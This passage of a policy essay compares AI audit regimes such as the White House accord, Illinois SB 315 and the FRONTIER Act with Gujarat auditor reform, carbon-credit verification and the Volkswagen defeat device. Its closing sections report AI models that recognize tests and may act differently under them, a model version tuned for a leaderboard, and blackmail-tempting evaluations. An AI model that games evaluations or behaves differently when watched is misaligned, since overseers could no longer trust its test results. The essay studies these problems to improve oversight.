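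Critics of METR worry more about its staff's friendships with people at AI companies. Disclosing these friendships helps readers allow for them but doesn't remove them, and banning them could exclude many of the people who understand the models best. The Gujarat auditors had worked for years in a corrupt market and still reported more honestly when their incentives changed. That is a reason to put more effort into how evaluators are selected, paid and back-checked than into finding evaluators with no connections. These measures are only a partial answer, because friendship can influence judgment in ways that a bonus for accurate dust readings doesn't address.

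### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI). The accord describes four layers of control, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Each company should monitor its models' abilities and behavior, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, and have an outside auditor or evaluator assess it. An independent board committee should receive all the reports and make sure that the company fixes any problems.

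The accord is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. It originally had no deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists those that the companies and the administration's AI task force added in December. By December 31, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX are each to hire an external auditor, form an internal safety team and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they "aim" to have held a board committee meeting.

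Each company will therefore hire its auditor a month before the standards that the auditor will check are due. Starting early could be useful if the auditor helps make the standards stricter, but it would then be judging standards it had helped to write. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

Unlike the Gujarat reforms, the accord still lets the company pick its auditor, and none of its four layers includes a second outside body to test the auditor's findings. Having the auditor report to a board committee is better than having it report to the managers responsible for the models, but the committee's members owe their duties to the company's shareholders. The promise to hire an auditor is at least easy to check, because by New Year's Day it should be clear which of the six companies have named one. The name won't show how much access the auditor has.

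### Illinois requires an annual audit

In July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require large AI developers to undergo a yearly outside audit, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The requirement begins in 2028 and applies to developers that make the most compute-heavy models and, together with their affiliates, have more than $500 million in annual revenue.

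Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), the developer retains the auditor and may pay it, but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the result. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for its work, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes, and must list its conflicts of interest and methods in the report.

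The ban on result-based pay would have prohibited the crudest deals in Gujarat, where plants could make payment depend on what the report said. But it doesn't cover R, the repeat business. A developer can still pay a flat fee this year and, if it dislikes the report, hire another auditor next year. The audit clause doesn't limit how often a developer may change auditors, and it doesn't provide for back-checks.

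The developer also controls what others see. It has 30 days to publish a summary and a copy of the report with "appropriate redactions", and to send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. Those officials may ask to see the report, but the law lets the developer redact that version too, to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. In Gujarat, the auditor's report went to the regulator as well as the plant. An Illinois official who suspects a bad audit may have to judge it from a copy the developer has redacted, though the developer must describe and justify the redactions.

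The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but frontier AI does not yet have these in a form that accountants would recognize. The auditor mainly checks whether the developer has complied with the law, which includes following its own safety framework, even if that framework is loosely written.

The fines are small for companies of this size. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives a maximum of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A first fine would be at most 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered. In Gujarat, honest reports changed the behavior of plants that faced closure but had little effect on plants that expected only a letter.

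### Licensed verifiers in the FRONTIER Act

Congress has considered a second kind of check on AI developers, by private bodies that the government licenses. The Great American AI Act, a draft bill from June 2026, would have a federal AI center license these "independent verification organizations" (DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026). Representative Jay Obernolte's FRONTIER Act, dated July 22, develops the idea and moves the licensing to a new under secretary of commerce.

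The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require large developers to get a yearly audit of whether they follow their own frameworks. Its rules on who chooses and pays the auditor are almost word for word those of Illinois. Very large developers, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years, would also have to retain a licensed verification organization. The organization would judge whether their safeguards are adequate, report at least every six months, and cover models that a company uses only internally.

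This second check fixes some of the problems with the first. The verifier would send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not edit it first. The report would have to describe any limits on the verifier's access. If models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, the under secretary would have to revoke the verifier's license, unless the verifier had reported the problem, recommended a sufficient remedy and been ignored. For a firm that only does verification, the threat of losing its license makes L very large and gives it a good reason to report problems in writing.

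The threat still depends on p. Safeguards may be inadequate for years before an attack or a leak reveals it, and a verifier might reasonably expect neither to happen during its contract. The developer would also still choose among licensed verifiers, each of which proposes its own tests and methods when it applies for its license. A developer could choose the verifier whose methods best suit its models, much as a company might prefer the ESG rater that scores it highest.

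The bill's standard leaves plenty of room for this, because safeguards are acceptable if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A back-check in Gujarat compared two measurements of the same dust, but two honest verifiers could disagree widely about a model's benefits and its risk, and neither could prove the other wrong.

The June draft would also have given verifiers a liability shield, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. A shield lowers L, since an auditor has less to lose from a careless report. But without one, few firms may accept the work if missing a single danger could lead to lawsuits over a catastrophe. A narrower shield that covered honest mistakes but not false statements would keep more of the incentive to report accurately.

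*Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, by Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for these organizations, compares the June draft's approach to a crash test because verifiers would examine the models as well as the company's paperwork. Fathom also notes that the proposals differ on what should follow a bad result. The June draft would let attorneys general ask a court to intervene. Anthropic's proposal would let the government block or deter a release, while OpenAI's would give it a mostly advisory role.

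### California and Virginia

Under California's SB 813, as Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) describes it, developers could volunteer for testing by outside panels and receive some legal immunity if they proved they met safety standards. The immunity might attract companies that would fight a mandatory audit, but it would also make a favorable verdict worth much more to developers, which would increase the pressure on any panel that competes for their business. The state would need to supervise the panels closely, or immunity could go to the developers that found the most lenient one.

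A second California bill, AB 1405, as first introduced, would have required auditors to register with the state and given the public a way to report auditor misconduct. In June 2026 the two bills' sponsors announced that they were amending the bills to work together, according to MLex's *California lawmakers proposing third-party assessments of AI systems* (2026).

Virginia's General Assembly chose to study the question first. In *Chapter 426*, it asked a state technology commission to report by November 1, 2026 on whether Virginia should develop a framework for verification organizations, what the framework would cost, and whether a state agency could license the organizations.

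The table compares these arrangements with the two systems in Gujarat. It leaves out California and Virginia, where the details were still changing or under study.

| Arrangement | Who picks the checker | Who pays | Who rechecks the work | Who sees the findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The plant | The plant | Nobody routinely | Plant and regulator |
| Gujarat, new system | A lottery | A central pool | Engineering colleges, for 20% of readings | Plant and regulator |
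| METR at Anthropic, autumn 2026 | Anthropic and METR, by agreement | No fee; free use of models | Nobody routinely | The public, after Anthropic's redactions |
| White House accord | The developer | The developer, as the one hiring | No second outside body | The board committee |
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | The developer, regardless of result | No back-check in the audit clause | State and public, after redactions |
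| FRONTIER Act, yearly audit | The developer | The developer, regardless of result | No back-check in the audit clause | Government and public, with redactions |
| FRONTIER Act, licensed verifier | The developer, from a licensed list | Verifier must disclose its funding | Government can revoke its license | Government and developer together |

Under all of the AI arrangements, the developer still chooses who checks its claims. Each has disclosure and conflict-of-interest rules like those Gujarat already had in some form, but none uses a lottery to assign the checker.

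### Could a central pool work for AI?

A pool could work much as it did in Gujarat. Developers would pay a levy to a public body, which would randomly assign each developer an auditor and pay the auditor a fixed fee. The FRONTIER Act already has large developers pay fees to cover the cost of registering them, so there is a precedent for collecting the money, but the practical objections are more serious.

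Only a handful of organizations can assess a frontier model in depth, and METR needed eleven weeks to answer one question about one company. Gujarat, by contrast, had 42 audit firms in the first year, and more of them volunteered for the new system than the researchers could use. Even a lottery among three AI auditors would stop a developer from dismissing one over a bad report. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in complex fields, where an auditor needs time to learn a client's affairs. A fixed term of, say, three years would allow that without letting the client decide on renewal. Steady fees from a pool might also attract more firms.

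A shortage of auditors also makes back-checks harder. If three organizations take turns checking each other, each has a reason to be lenient with the others. The engineering colleges that did the back-checks in Gujarat avoided this problem because they worked in a separate market. University laboratories or government institutes could do the same for AI, provided they were not also hoping for contracts from developers.

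Secrecy is a stronger objection to an auditor lottery for AI developers than it was for textile plants. A lottery could force a developer to show unreleased models to a firm it doesn't trust, perhaps one with ties to a competitor. Stolen model weights or leaked details of a safeguard could do serious damage. Illinois and the FRONTIER Act already let developers restrict auditors' notes and require them to work on the premises, and these rules would protect secrets equally well if someone else chose the auditor. A developer could also have the right to reject one auditor for a stated conflict of interest, as lawyers can with jurors, but an unlimited right to object would in effect let developers choose their own auditors again.

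A government agency that selects and pays auditors can favor lenient ones to help national companies win, or send hostile ones to a company that has annoyed the president. Licensing creates some of the same power, since whoever decides which firms qualify also decides what kinds of audits are possible. Assigning auditors by public lottery, with published results, leaves officials less discretion than an ordinary contract does. Officials could still manipulate the list of eligible auditors, so a body that the president cannot easily replace should probably control it.

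The hardest part to copy is paying auditors for accuracy, because it requires a second measurement that everyone accepts. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it "remains notoriously difficult" to build AI evaluations that measure what assessors want them to. A regulator that paid auditors for agreeing with a back-checker on whether a model might someday deceive its developer would mostly reward them for guessing the common opinion.

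Many of the facts that such judgments rely on are easier to recheck. A second team can rerun a jailbreak test with new questions, or count how often a classifier ran in a random sample of conversations, including those with contractors. A regulator could start by back-checking these facts and tying auditors' pay to the results, while leaving the broader judgments open to debate.

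## Carbon credits and claims about what would have happened otherwise

Back-checks worked in Gujarat because a second team could measure the gas from the same chimney. A carbon credit depends partly on what emissions would have been without a given project, which nobody can measure. Each credit represents one metric ton of carbon dioxide that a project removed from the air or kept out of it. Most buyers use credits to offset their own emissions, so if the reduction never happened, those emissions are not offset.

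### The arithmetic of a credit

A project earns credits according to this formula:

credits = baseline emissions − project emissions − leakage

The baseline is an estimate of what emissions would have been without the project. Project emissions are those that still occurred with the project in place, and leakage is emissions the project shifted elsewhere, as when loggers move to the next valley.

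A hypothetical project protects a forest of 100,000 hectares, each storing 400 tons of carbon dioxide. In a year, people clear 400 hectares of the forest, and loggers displaced by the project clear another 100 hectares nearby. The number of credits then depends on how much clearing the project developer assumes would have happened without protection.

| Assumed clearing without the project | Baseline (tons) | Project emissions (tons) | Leakage (tons) | Credits |
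|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% a year | 200,000 | 160,000 | 40,000 | 0 |
| 1% a year | 400,000 | 160,000 | 40,000 | 200,000 |
| 2% a year | 800,000 | 160,000 | 40,000 | 600,000 |

Raising the assumed deforestation rate from 1% to 2% triples the number of credits, even though the same trees are standing. At $10 a credit, the extra credits are worth $4 million a year.

A project must also be "additional", meaning it would not have happened without the money from credits. A promise not to log a forest, for example, doesn't reduce emissions if the owner never planned to log it.

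### How an honest verifier certifies a false number

The project developer makes the estimates, following a methodology published by a registry such as Verra or the Gold Standard. An accredited verifier, whom the developer usually pays, checks the result, and the registry issues the credits.

In the example, the verifier can confirm the 400 cleared hectares from satellite images and site visits. For the baseline, it can confirm only that the developer chose a reference region the methodology allows and projected that region's past clearing forward correctly. Unlike the auditors in Gujarat, who broke the rules, a carbon verifier can follow the rules carefully and still approve a false baseline, because the rules may allow an unrepresentative region. Probst, Toetzke and colleagues (2024) note in *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects* that registries'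 rules often let developers pick the methods and data that yield the most credits.

### Forests compared with similar forests

In *Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation work* (2023), West, Wunder and colleagues tested the baselines of 27 Verra-certified projects in Peru, Colombia, Cambodia and three African countries. For each site, they combined several areas in the same country under similar deforestation pressure into a "synthetic control", weighted so that its clearing matched the site's before the project began. They used clearing in the control after that date to estimate how much would have occurred without the project. Unlike a forecast made in advance, this estimate reflects later changes in crop prices or government policy.

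After the researchers dropped poor matches, 26 sites remained, and only six showed evidence of less clearing than their controls. Eighteen projects had published enough data for the researchers to recalculate their credits. The developers of these projects had expected up to 89 million credits by 2020, but the researchers judged that 5.5million of them, or 6%, represented real reductions. Buyers had already used 14.6 million credits from these projects to offset emissions.

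West and colleagues suggest three reasons for the inflated baselines. Developers may have extrapolated from unusually bad years, the rules tended to fix a baseline for ten years even if conditions changed, and some developers may have exaggerated to sell more credits. A verifier working from the methodology would have had trouble telling these causes apart.

### Which kinds of project did better

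Probst and colleagues pooled 14 studies of 2,346 projects. These projects had issued 972 million credits, about a fifth of all credits issued by then. They included only studies with a credible comparison, such as similar land without a project or the same factory before it could earn credits. They estimated that less than 16% of the credits represented real emission reductions.

| Project type | Share of credits judged real | Main problem |
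|---|---|---|
| Wind farms in China | 0% | No sign that they needed the credit money |
| Forest management in the United States | 0% | Owners enrolled land that they already logged lightly |
| Efficient cookstoves | 11% | Developers overstated the fuel saved |
| Destruction of SF6, an industrial gas | 16% | Plants produced more gas when destroying it paid |
| Avoided deforestation | 25% | Inflated baselines |
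| Destruction of HFC-23, an industrial gas | 68% | As for SF6, but milder |

The zeros mean that the studies found no statistically significant reduction. In the American forests, the baseline was often the regional average of carbon stored in that type of forest. Owners whose land already held more than the average could enroll it, change nothing and collect credits for the difference, even if every measurement in the project was accurate.

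HFC-23 projects did best. A plant has no business reason to destroy this waste gas unless somebody pays or orders it to, so the projects were probably additional. The plant can also measure how much it destroys. Among cookstove projects, those that metered stove or fuel use directly carried the least risk of excess credits. Most instead relied on occasional surveys, in which people may give the answer they think the developer wants. When researchers in India randomly gave efficient stoves to 96 of 187 households, firewood use did not fall significantly, and 40% of the households with new stoves kept using their old ones.

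A meter can't measure the baseline, though. Two HFC-23 plants made less waste gas in periods when they could not claim credits for it. At two SF6 projects, waste gas was up to 85 times the standard values of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The meters may have recorded the destroyed gas correctly, but much of it would not have existed without the credits.

### Objections and reforms

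In *Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects*, Mitchard, Carstairs and colleagues (2023) called for West and colleagues to retract or heavily revise their forest study. One of the critics sat on an advisory group for Verra's standard, and several worked for Space Intelligence, a forest-mapping company.

Their best objection is about the satellite data. They calculate from an earlier study that, in the drier parts of Africa, the data set detected only 19% of real clearing and wrongly marked 8% of intact forest as cleared. If a project there saved 1,000 hectares from clearing, the data would show a difference of only 1,000 × (0.19 − 0.08), or 110 hectares. In wet tropical forest, by the same formula, the data would understate the benefit by only about 17%.

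The critics also found strange matches between projects and comparison areas. One Congolese project in dense rainforest had four comparison areas. Three were mostly savanna, and the fourth was over 600 kilometers away. When the critics removed one filter from the matching procedure, the result reversed at seven sites. They also found two calculation errors, and correcting these raised the share of real credits from the 6.1% published in *Science* to 9.8%.

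Even with the corrected arithmetic, nine credits in ten lack support. Poor satellite data could hide real successes in Africa but would explain much less of the shortfall in wet forests. A separate team, led by Alejandro Guizar-Coutiño, judged the projects more favorably and found that they had roughly halved deforestation, but this was still well short of what the projects had claimed. For the 26 projects that both teams studied, Probst and colleagues calculated that 10.5% of credits were real using West's estimates and 18.5% using Guizar-Coutiño's. The two teams' scores for these projects correlated at only 0.4, lower than the average for ESG raters. The evidence for a large overall shortfall is therefore good, but a buyer shouldn't put much trust in either team's estimate for a single project.

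Registries have changed some rules. Verra and the Gold Standard stopped accepting wind farms in most countries, although a newer registry, the Global Carbon Council, still accepts them. In late 2023 Verra published a methodology for avoided deforestation in which Verra, instead of the developer, supplies the baseline, using data on a whole region. West and colleagues had recommended regional baselines set by government agencies, partly to give developers less room to game them. Verra is not a government agency, and it earns a fee on each credit it issues. The studies above covered projects under older rules, so they can't show whether the change has worked.

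### Claims that a model adds little danger

AI developers make the same kind of claim when they write that a model gives attackers little extra help. Researchers call this help "uplift", the difference between what people can do with a model and what they could do without it. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 5 gave only "limited" uplift to people who could not otherwise make chemical or biological weapons.

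Developers of forest carbon projects and of AI models both benefit from a high estimate of the harm that would happen without their product. A forest project earns more if people would otherwise have cleared many trees, and a model looks safer if attackers would have succeeded anyway.

AI researchers have a big advantage because they can create the missing comparison. They recruit volunteers, give the model to a random half and let the other half use only ordinary tools such as a search engine. The second group's results are the baseline. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids using "uplift" to describe such studies because the word implies that the model helps, which the evidence does not always support.

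### Two trials with similar models

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial of this kind. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience spent up to eight weeks on tasks that imitate the steps for building a virus. Seventy-seven of them had the internet and the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without the usual safety classifiers. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

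Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group. A developer would be wrong to quote this as proof of no uplift. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% and 19%, and with so few people finishing, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

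In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 novices on computer-based biology problems, using several of the same models. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it, and on three of four tests they beat experts who had only the internet. The models often did better alone than with a novice, so the novices weren't making full use of them.

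In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) reviewed the laboratory participants' conversations with the models and concluded that a chatbot's inability to teach manual skill only partly explains the lack of uplift. Many participants had already gone wrong at a step that required no laboratory skill, and the models had often given bad advice. Models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes, so the laboratory result is a poor guide to what current models would do.

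Trial results go out of date quickly because developers release new models before a trial finishes. One of the researchers behind the laboratory trial counted four new frontier models launched while it was running (METR, 2026). The trial cost $1.9 million and needed four people's full attention for over a year. The researcher recommends running one about every six months to check the faster tests that developers use before each release.

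### Who sets the baseline

Small choices in a trial's design can decide its result. In Anthropic's weapons-planning trial, the internet-only group scored 25%, and the threshold was 2.8 times that group's score. Nobody can score above 100%, so if the internet-only group had scored 36% or more, no model could have crossed the threshold, however dangerous it was. Recruiting people with slightly more training, or giving them an easier task, might have been enough to raise the group's score that far.

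*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, tries to settle such choices in advance. It sets both a minimum and a maximum level of training for most participants. It also measures help with writing a new plan separately from help with improving an old one, since a model may be good at only one. The researchers confirmed material uplift for radiological weapons but not for chemical, biological or nuclear ones. Writing down the criteria first makes it harder to choose a flattering comparison afterward, but a developer's own staff still helped choose them.

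Trials with novices also don't test what may be the worse danger, that a model could help a trained team past its last few obstacles. METR's author wants researchers to start piloting trials with experts, though experts are harder to recruit and their success is harder to define.

The results of a trial depend as much on the tools participants use as on the participants themselves. Participants in the laboratory trial had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. A determined attacker would have longer to learn and might use specialized software built on top of the models. Even a perfect trial would not show how much uplift in a classroom or laboratory raises the chance of an attack. Forecasters surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute made an informed guess that a fivefold uplift in a repeat of the laboratory trial would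 go with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

For most of the tests in system cards, the developer makes all these choices. The laboratory trial was more independent. The research group Active Site ran it and registered the main outcome before participants started. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry group, helped fund the trial and had a representative on the advisory board that authorized publication, but funders had no authority over the design. A reform like Verra's would go further by having an outside body choose the participants, tools and comparison for every developer, which would also make their results comparable.

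### When the baseline is another model

A developer may instead claim that its model adds little to what competitors already offer. This "marginal risk" argument can be sensible, because withholding a model does little good if an attacker can download an equally capable one. OpenAI's exception for "critical risk" models that a competitor has already matched is based on similar reasoning.

Measuring only the risk each model adds can hide a growing total, because the baseline rises with every release. Suppose each new model raises an attacker's chance of success by 10% compared with the best model already available. Each developer can truthfully say that it added little, yet after ten releases the chance is 2.6 times what it was. Anthropic's February risk report dealt with this fairly well by also considering the risk if every developer behaved as Anthropic did.

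Outsiders also need to know whether the competitor's model gives attackers the same help. Its safeguards may keep the public from using a dangerous ability that the model has. Comparing the two models' test scores with safeguards off would then overstate the help attackers already have and make the new release look safer than it is.

Sometimes a developer compares a new model with one of its own earlier models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that on chemical and biological risks the model "differed only modestly" from Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic still gave Opus 5.5 the same expanded biological safeguards as two other recent models. But to learn how much danger the model adds in total, a reader has to trace the comparisons back to a model that was tested against people working without AI.

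### What a safety case can and can't fix

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain began requiring them for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988, and engineers also write them for railways and nuclear plants. Anthropic's August risk report contains something close to a safety case for misaligned models, which pursue goals their developer didn't intend. The report breaks the argument into eight numbered claims, two of which have subclaims.

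This format lets a critic challenge one step without disputing the whole verdict. For example, a safety case for Anthropic's bioweapons classifiers would have needed the claim that the classifiers covered all traffic except that of certain listed users. The contractors' conversations would have disproved that claim.

Other lines are harder to test, such as claim 7 in Anthropic's argument, that "threat modeling is sufficient", which roughly means the company hasn't overlooked an important way for things to go wrong. Some of the other claims provide a backup if another is wrong. Claim 3 is that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and claim 6 is that safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe even if it exists. If claim 3 had a 5% chance of being wrong and the safeguards had a 40% chance of failing, there would be only a 2% chance of both happening, provided the two were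 unrelated. A danger nobody thought of could get past all of these claims at once.

An uplift claim in a safety case still depends on a baseline. The case's structure should show readers where the argument uses that baseline and how much depends on it, but they also need a trial, or at least a good reason, to believe the baseline is right.

The people who write a safety case also tend to know which answer they want. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case had been finished the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found that the safety case had missed the dangers that led to the fire, largely because the people involved had assumed from the start that an aircraft with thirty years of service was safe.

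## Volkswagen and products that behave differently under test

A test can correct the kind of assumption that misled the Nimrod's engineers only if the product behaves during the test as it does in use. From 2009 to 2015, Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel vehicles in the United States with software that fully activated the pollution controls only during official tests. An AI model could also behave differently under test, even if nobody programmed it to, because many models can distinguish tests from ordinary use.

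### A test with a published script

A carmaker needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before selling a new model in the United States. To get one, it submits results from a standard laboratory test, in which a driver runs the car on rollers through a fixed sequence of speeds while instruments measure the exhaust. The fixed sequence makes results comparable across cars and lets a second laboratory repeat the measurement. The sequence is public, so carmakers know in advance how the car will be driven.

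The law already required carmakers to describe and justify any feature that adjusted the pollution controls according to speed, temperature or similar conditions. A feature that weakened the controls in normal driving without good reason was an illegal "defeat device". But the EPA depended largely on carmakers to disclose these features.

In a statement of facts agreed with the US Justice Department, Volkswagen admitted that its engineers realized in 2006 that they could not build a diesel that met strict new limits on nitrogen oxides and attracted enough American buyers. They wrote software that recognized the published speed sequences of the emissions test. When some engineers objected that autumn, a supervisor told them to go ahead and, in substance, not to get caught. In cars with larger engines, weaker controls also used less of the urea solution that cleans the exhaust, which allowed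 a smaller tank and a bigger trunk.

In 2012 some Volkswagen cars began to break down. Engineers suspected that the software was leaving the cars in test mode on the road, which strained the exhaust system. They made the cars start in road mode and had the software check whether the steering wheel was being turned, since nobody turns it when a car is on test rollers. Volkswagen installed this change in cars it had already sold and told customers that it was an improvement.

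### Three cars and a set of portable instruments

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a nonprofit research group, hired West Virginia University to find out how European diesels performed on American roads. The award was about $69,000, according to the university's slides (West Virginia University, 2019). Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, fitted three cars with portable instruments to sample their exhaust on the road and drove them over five routes in California, including freeways, city streets and mountain roads. The California Air Resources Board, the state's air regulator, tested two of the cars in its laboratory.

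| Car | Nitrogen oxides in the laboratory | Nitrogen oxides on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | About half the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| Volkswagen Passat | About 40% of the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| BMW X5 | Not among the two cars tested | At or below the limit, but about 10 times it on hilly rural roads |

The Passat also averaged six times the limit on a trip of nearly 4,000 kilometers between California and Washington State. The road tests began with warm engines, which normally pollute less than cold ones, so a cold start could not explain the gap.

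Real driving can demand more of an engine than the laboratory test does, so high emissions on the road don't prove cheating. The BMW exceeded the limit on hills too, but it met the limit on the other routes, which made it harder to blame driving conditions for the Volkswagens' results. The 2014 report named no carmakers and warned against generalizing from three cars. After the scandal broke, WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identified the two dirtiest cars as Volkswagens.

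Volkswagen employees learned of the results in March 2014. California and the EPA ran their own tests and asked increasingly specific questions, while the company blamed driving patterns and technical faults. Regulators then threatened not to certify Volkswagen's 2016 models. On August 19, 2015, an employee ignored the script supervisors had approved and told California officials that some cars treated their exhaust differently when tested on rollers. Volkswagen formally admitted to the defeat device on September 3. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. The university could measure the gap, but getting an explanation took a regulator with the power to keep the next year's cars off the market.

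### What regulators changed

Before the scandal, carmakers retested some customers' cars, and the EPA tested a few dozen vehicles a year after sale, mostly with the kinds of laboratory test that the software could recognize. These checks missed the cheating. According to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the agency added screening for defeat devices on September 25, 2015, a week after it publicly accused Volkswagen. The Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* reports that a settlement required the company to test its cars with the same type of portable equipment that had revealed the cheating.

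The European Union made a road test part of the approval process from 2017. It had started work on the test before the scandal, and ICCT (2014) had already compiled road measurements of 15 diesels, mostly from organizations involved in drafting the test. A drive in ordinary traffic never follows exactly the same sequence of speeds, so software can't identify the test just by looking for a fixed sequence. The rules at first let new diesels emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road, but the EU later reduced this allowance.

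The EU also stopped relying so heavily on the national authority that had first approved a car. Since September 2020, every member state has had to check some of the cars already on its market. The European Commission can test cars itself, order recalls and fine carmakers up to €30,000 per car. *Joint Research Centre 2017 light-duty vehicles emissions testing* (Clairotte, Valverde and colleagues, 2018) describes tests that the Commission's research center ran in preparation.

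Later measurements show a smaller gap. Roadside sensors in several European cities have recorded much lower nitrogen oxide emissions from diesels approved under the road test than from earlier ones. The road test is probably not the only cause, because carmakers also faced lawsuits and a harder laboratory test in those years. The road test did not clean up older cars, and the problem went well beyond Volkswagen. ICCT researchers reviewed tests of European diesels built before the change and, using thresholds they had developed themselves, found suspicious emissions in 77% to 100% of tests and vehicle averages.

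### Tuned models and substituted models

An AI test can mislead because the developer tuned the model for the test or deployed a different version, or because the model recognized the test and behaved better.

OpenAI's planted-target test, in which Astra never went after the target, shows why tuning is hard to rule out. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company drew on the Hugging Face break-in when it designed the test. Astra may have better judgment in general, or its training may have covered situations much like this one. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI revised it to explain which tests it had built after training and how this one related to the training. It also cautioned that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". Readers would need the same information about every test to judge what a good score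 means.

A developer can simply submit a different version of its model for evaluation than the one it releases. In April 2025 Meta submitted an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model, tuned for conversation, to a public ranking of chatbots. The publicly released version later ranked far lower.

Other differences between versions have a safety purpose. Anthropic's products Fable and Mythos are the same model, with classifiers added to Fable (*Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*), so a jailbreak test of one can't show how well the other resists. In June 2026 Anthropic announced that it would also alter some of Fable's answers about AI research without telling users, but it withdrew the policy after researchers objected (Willison, 2026). Anthropic had expected to alter about 0.03% of traffic, so a tester who sent 1,000 typical requests would have had about a one-in-four chance of receiving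 at least one altered answer.

### Models that recognize tests

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. It used 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real conversations and coding work. A model's score was the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's earlier ones.

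These scores probably overstate what models notice on their own, because the researchers asked the question directly. The real transcripts also came from public collections that may not resemble any developer's traffic. But the ability doesn't seem to depend only on being asked. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that in all six models it studied, internal activity differed between test prompts and prompts from real use.

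Developers have reported the same thing in their system cards. Li and colleagues note that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, mentioned being tested 20% of the time early in training and 80% later. For Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic withheld the full results of three scenarios designed to tempt a model into crimes such as blackmail. Anthropic explained that it did not trust the results to represent real behavior because the model had often recognized the scenarios (quoted in Willison, 2025). In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 showed significant awareness of being tested but did not always put it into words. Anthropic also found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more than earlier models had.

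Outside evaluators face the same difficulty. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an evaluator that declined to give an assessment because the model seemed to recognize the test. gentic.news' *The Hidden Challenge of AI Evaluation* (2026) identifies the evaluator as Apollo Research and the model as Claude Opus 4.6. The AI Assurance Levels that Brundage and colleagues proposed rank audits partly by how well they resist deception by the company, but a model could mislead an auditor even if the company were honest.

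The evidence on whether recognizing a test changes a model's behavior is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument* cites a 2026 experiment by Knecht and colleagues in which models behaved much the same whether or not they mentioned being tested. It also cites a 2026 study by Nayan and colleagues, which found that recognizing a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. However, several teams have changed models' safety-related behavior by adjusting the internal activity associated with awareness of a test. Recognition can therefore affect behavior, but a model that mentions a test isn't necessarily behaving better because of it.

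Recognizing a test may even make a model behave worse. Volkswagen's software had a fixed target, but a model has to guess what the tester wants. OpenAI describes how a model might correctly recognize a safety test but wrongly assume that it will be rewarded for following dangerous instructions. A model may also take risks in a simulation because it thinks they have no consequences. A bad score, like a good one, can therefore misrepresent how the model would behave outside the test.

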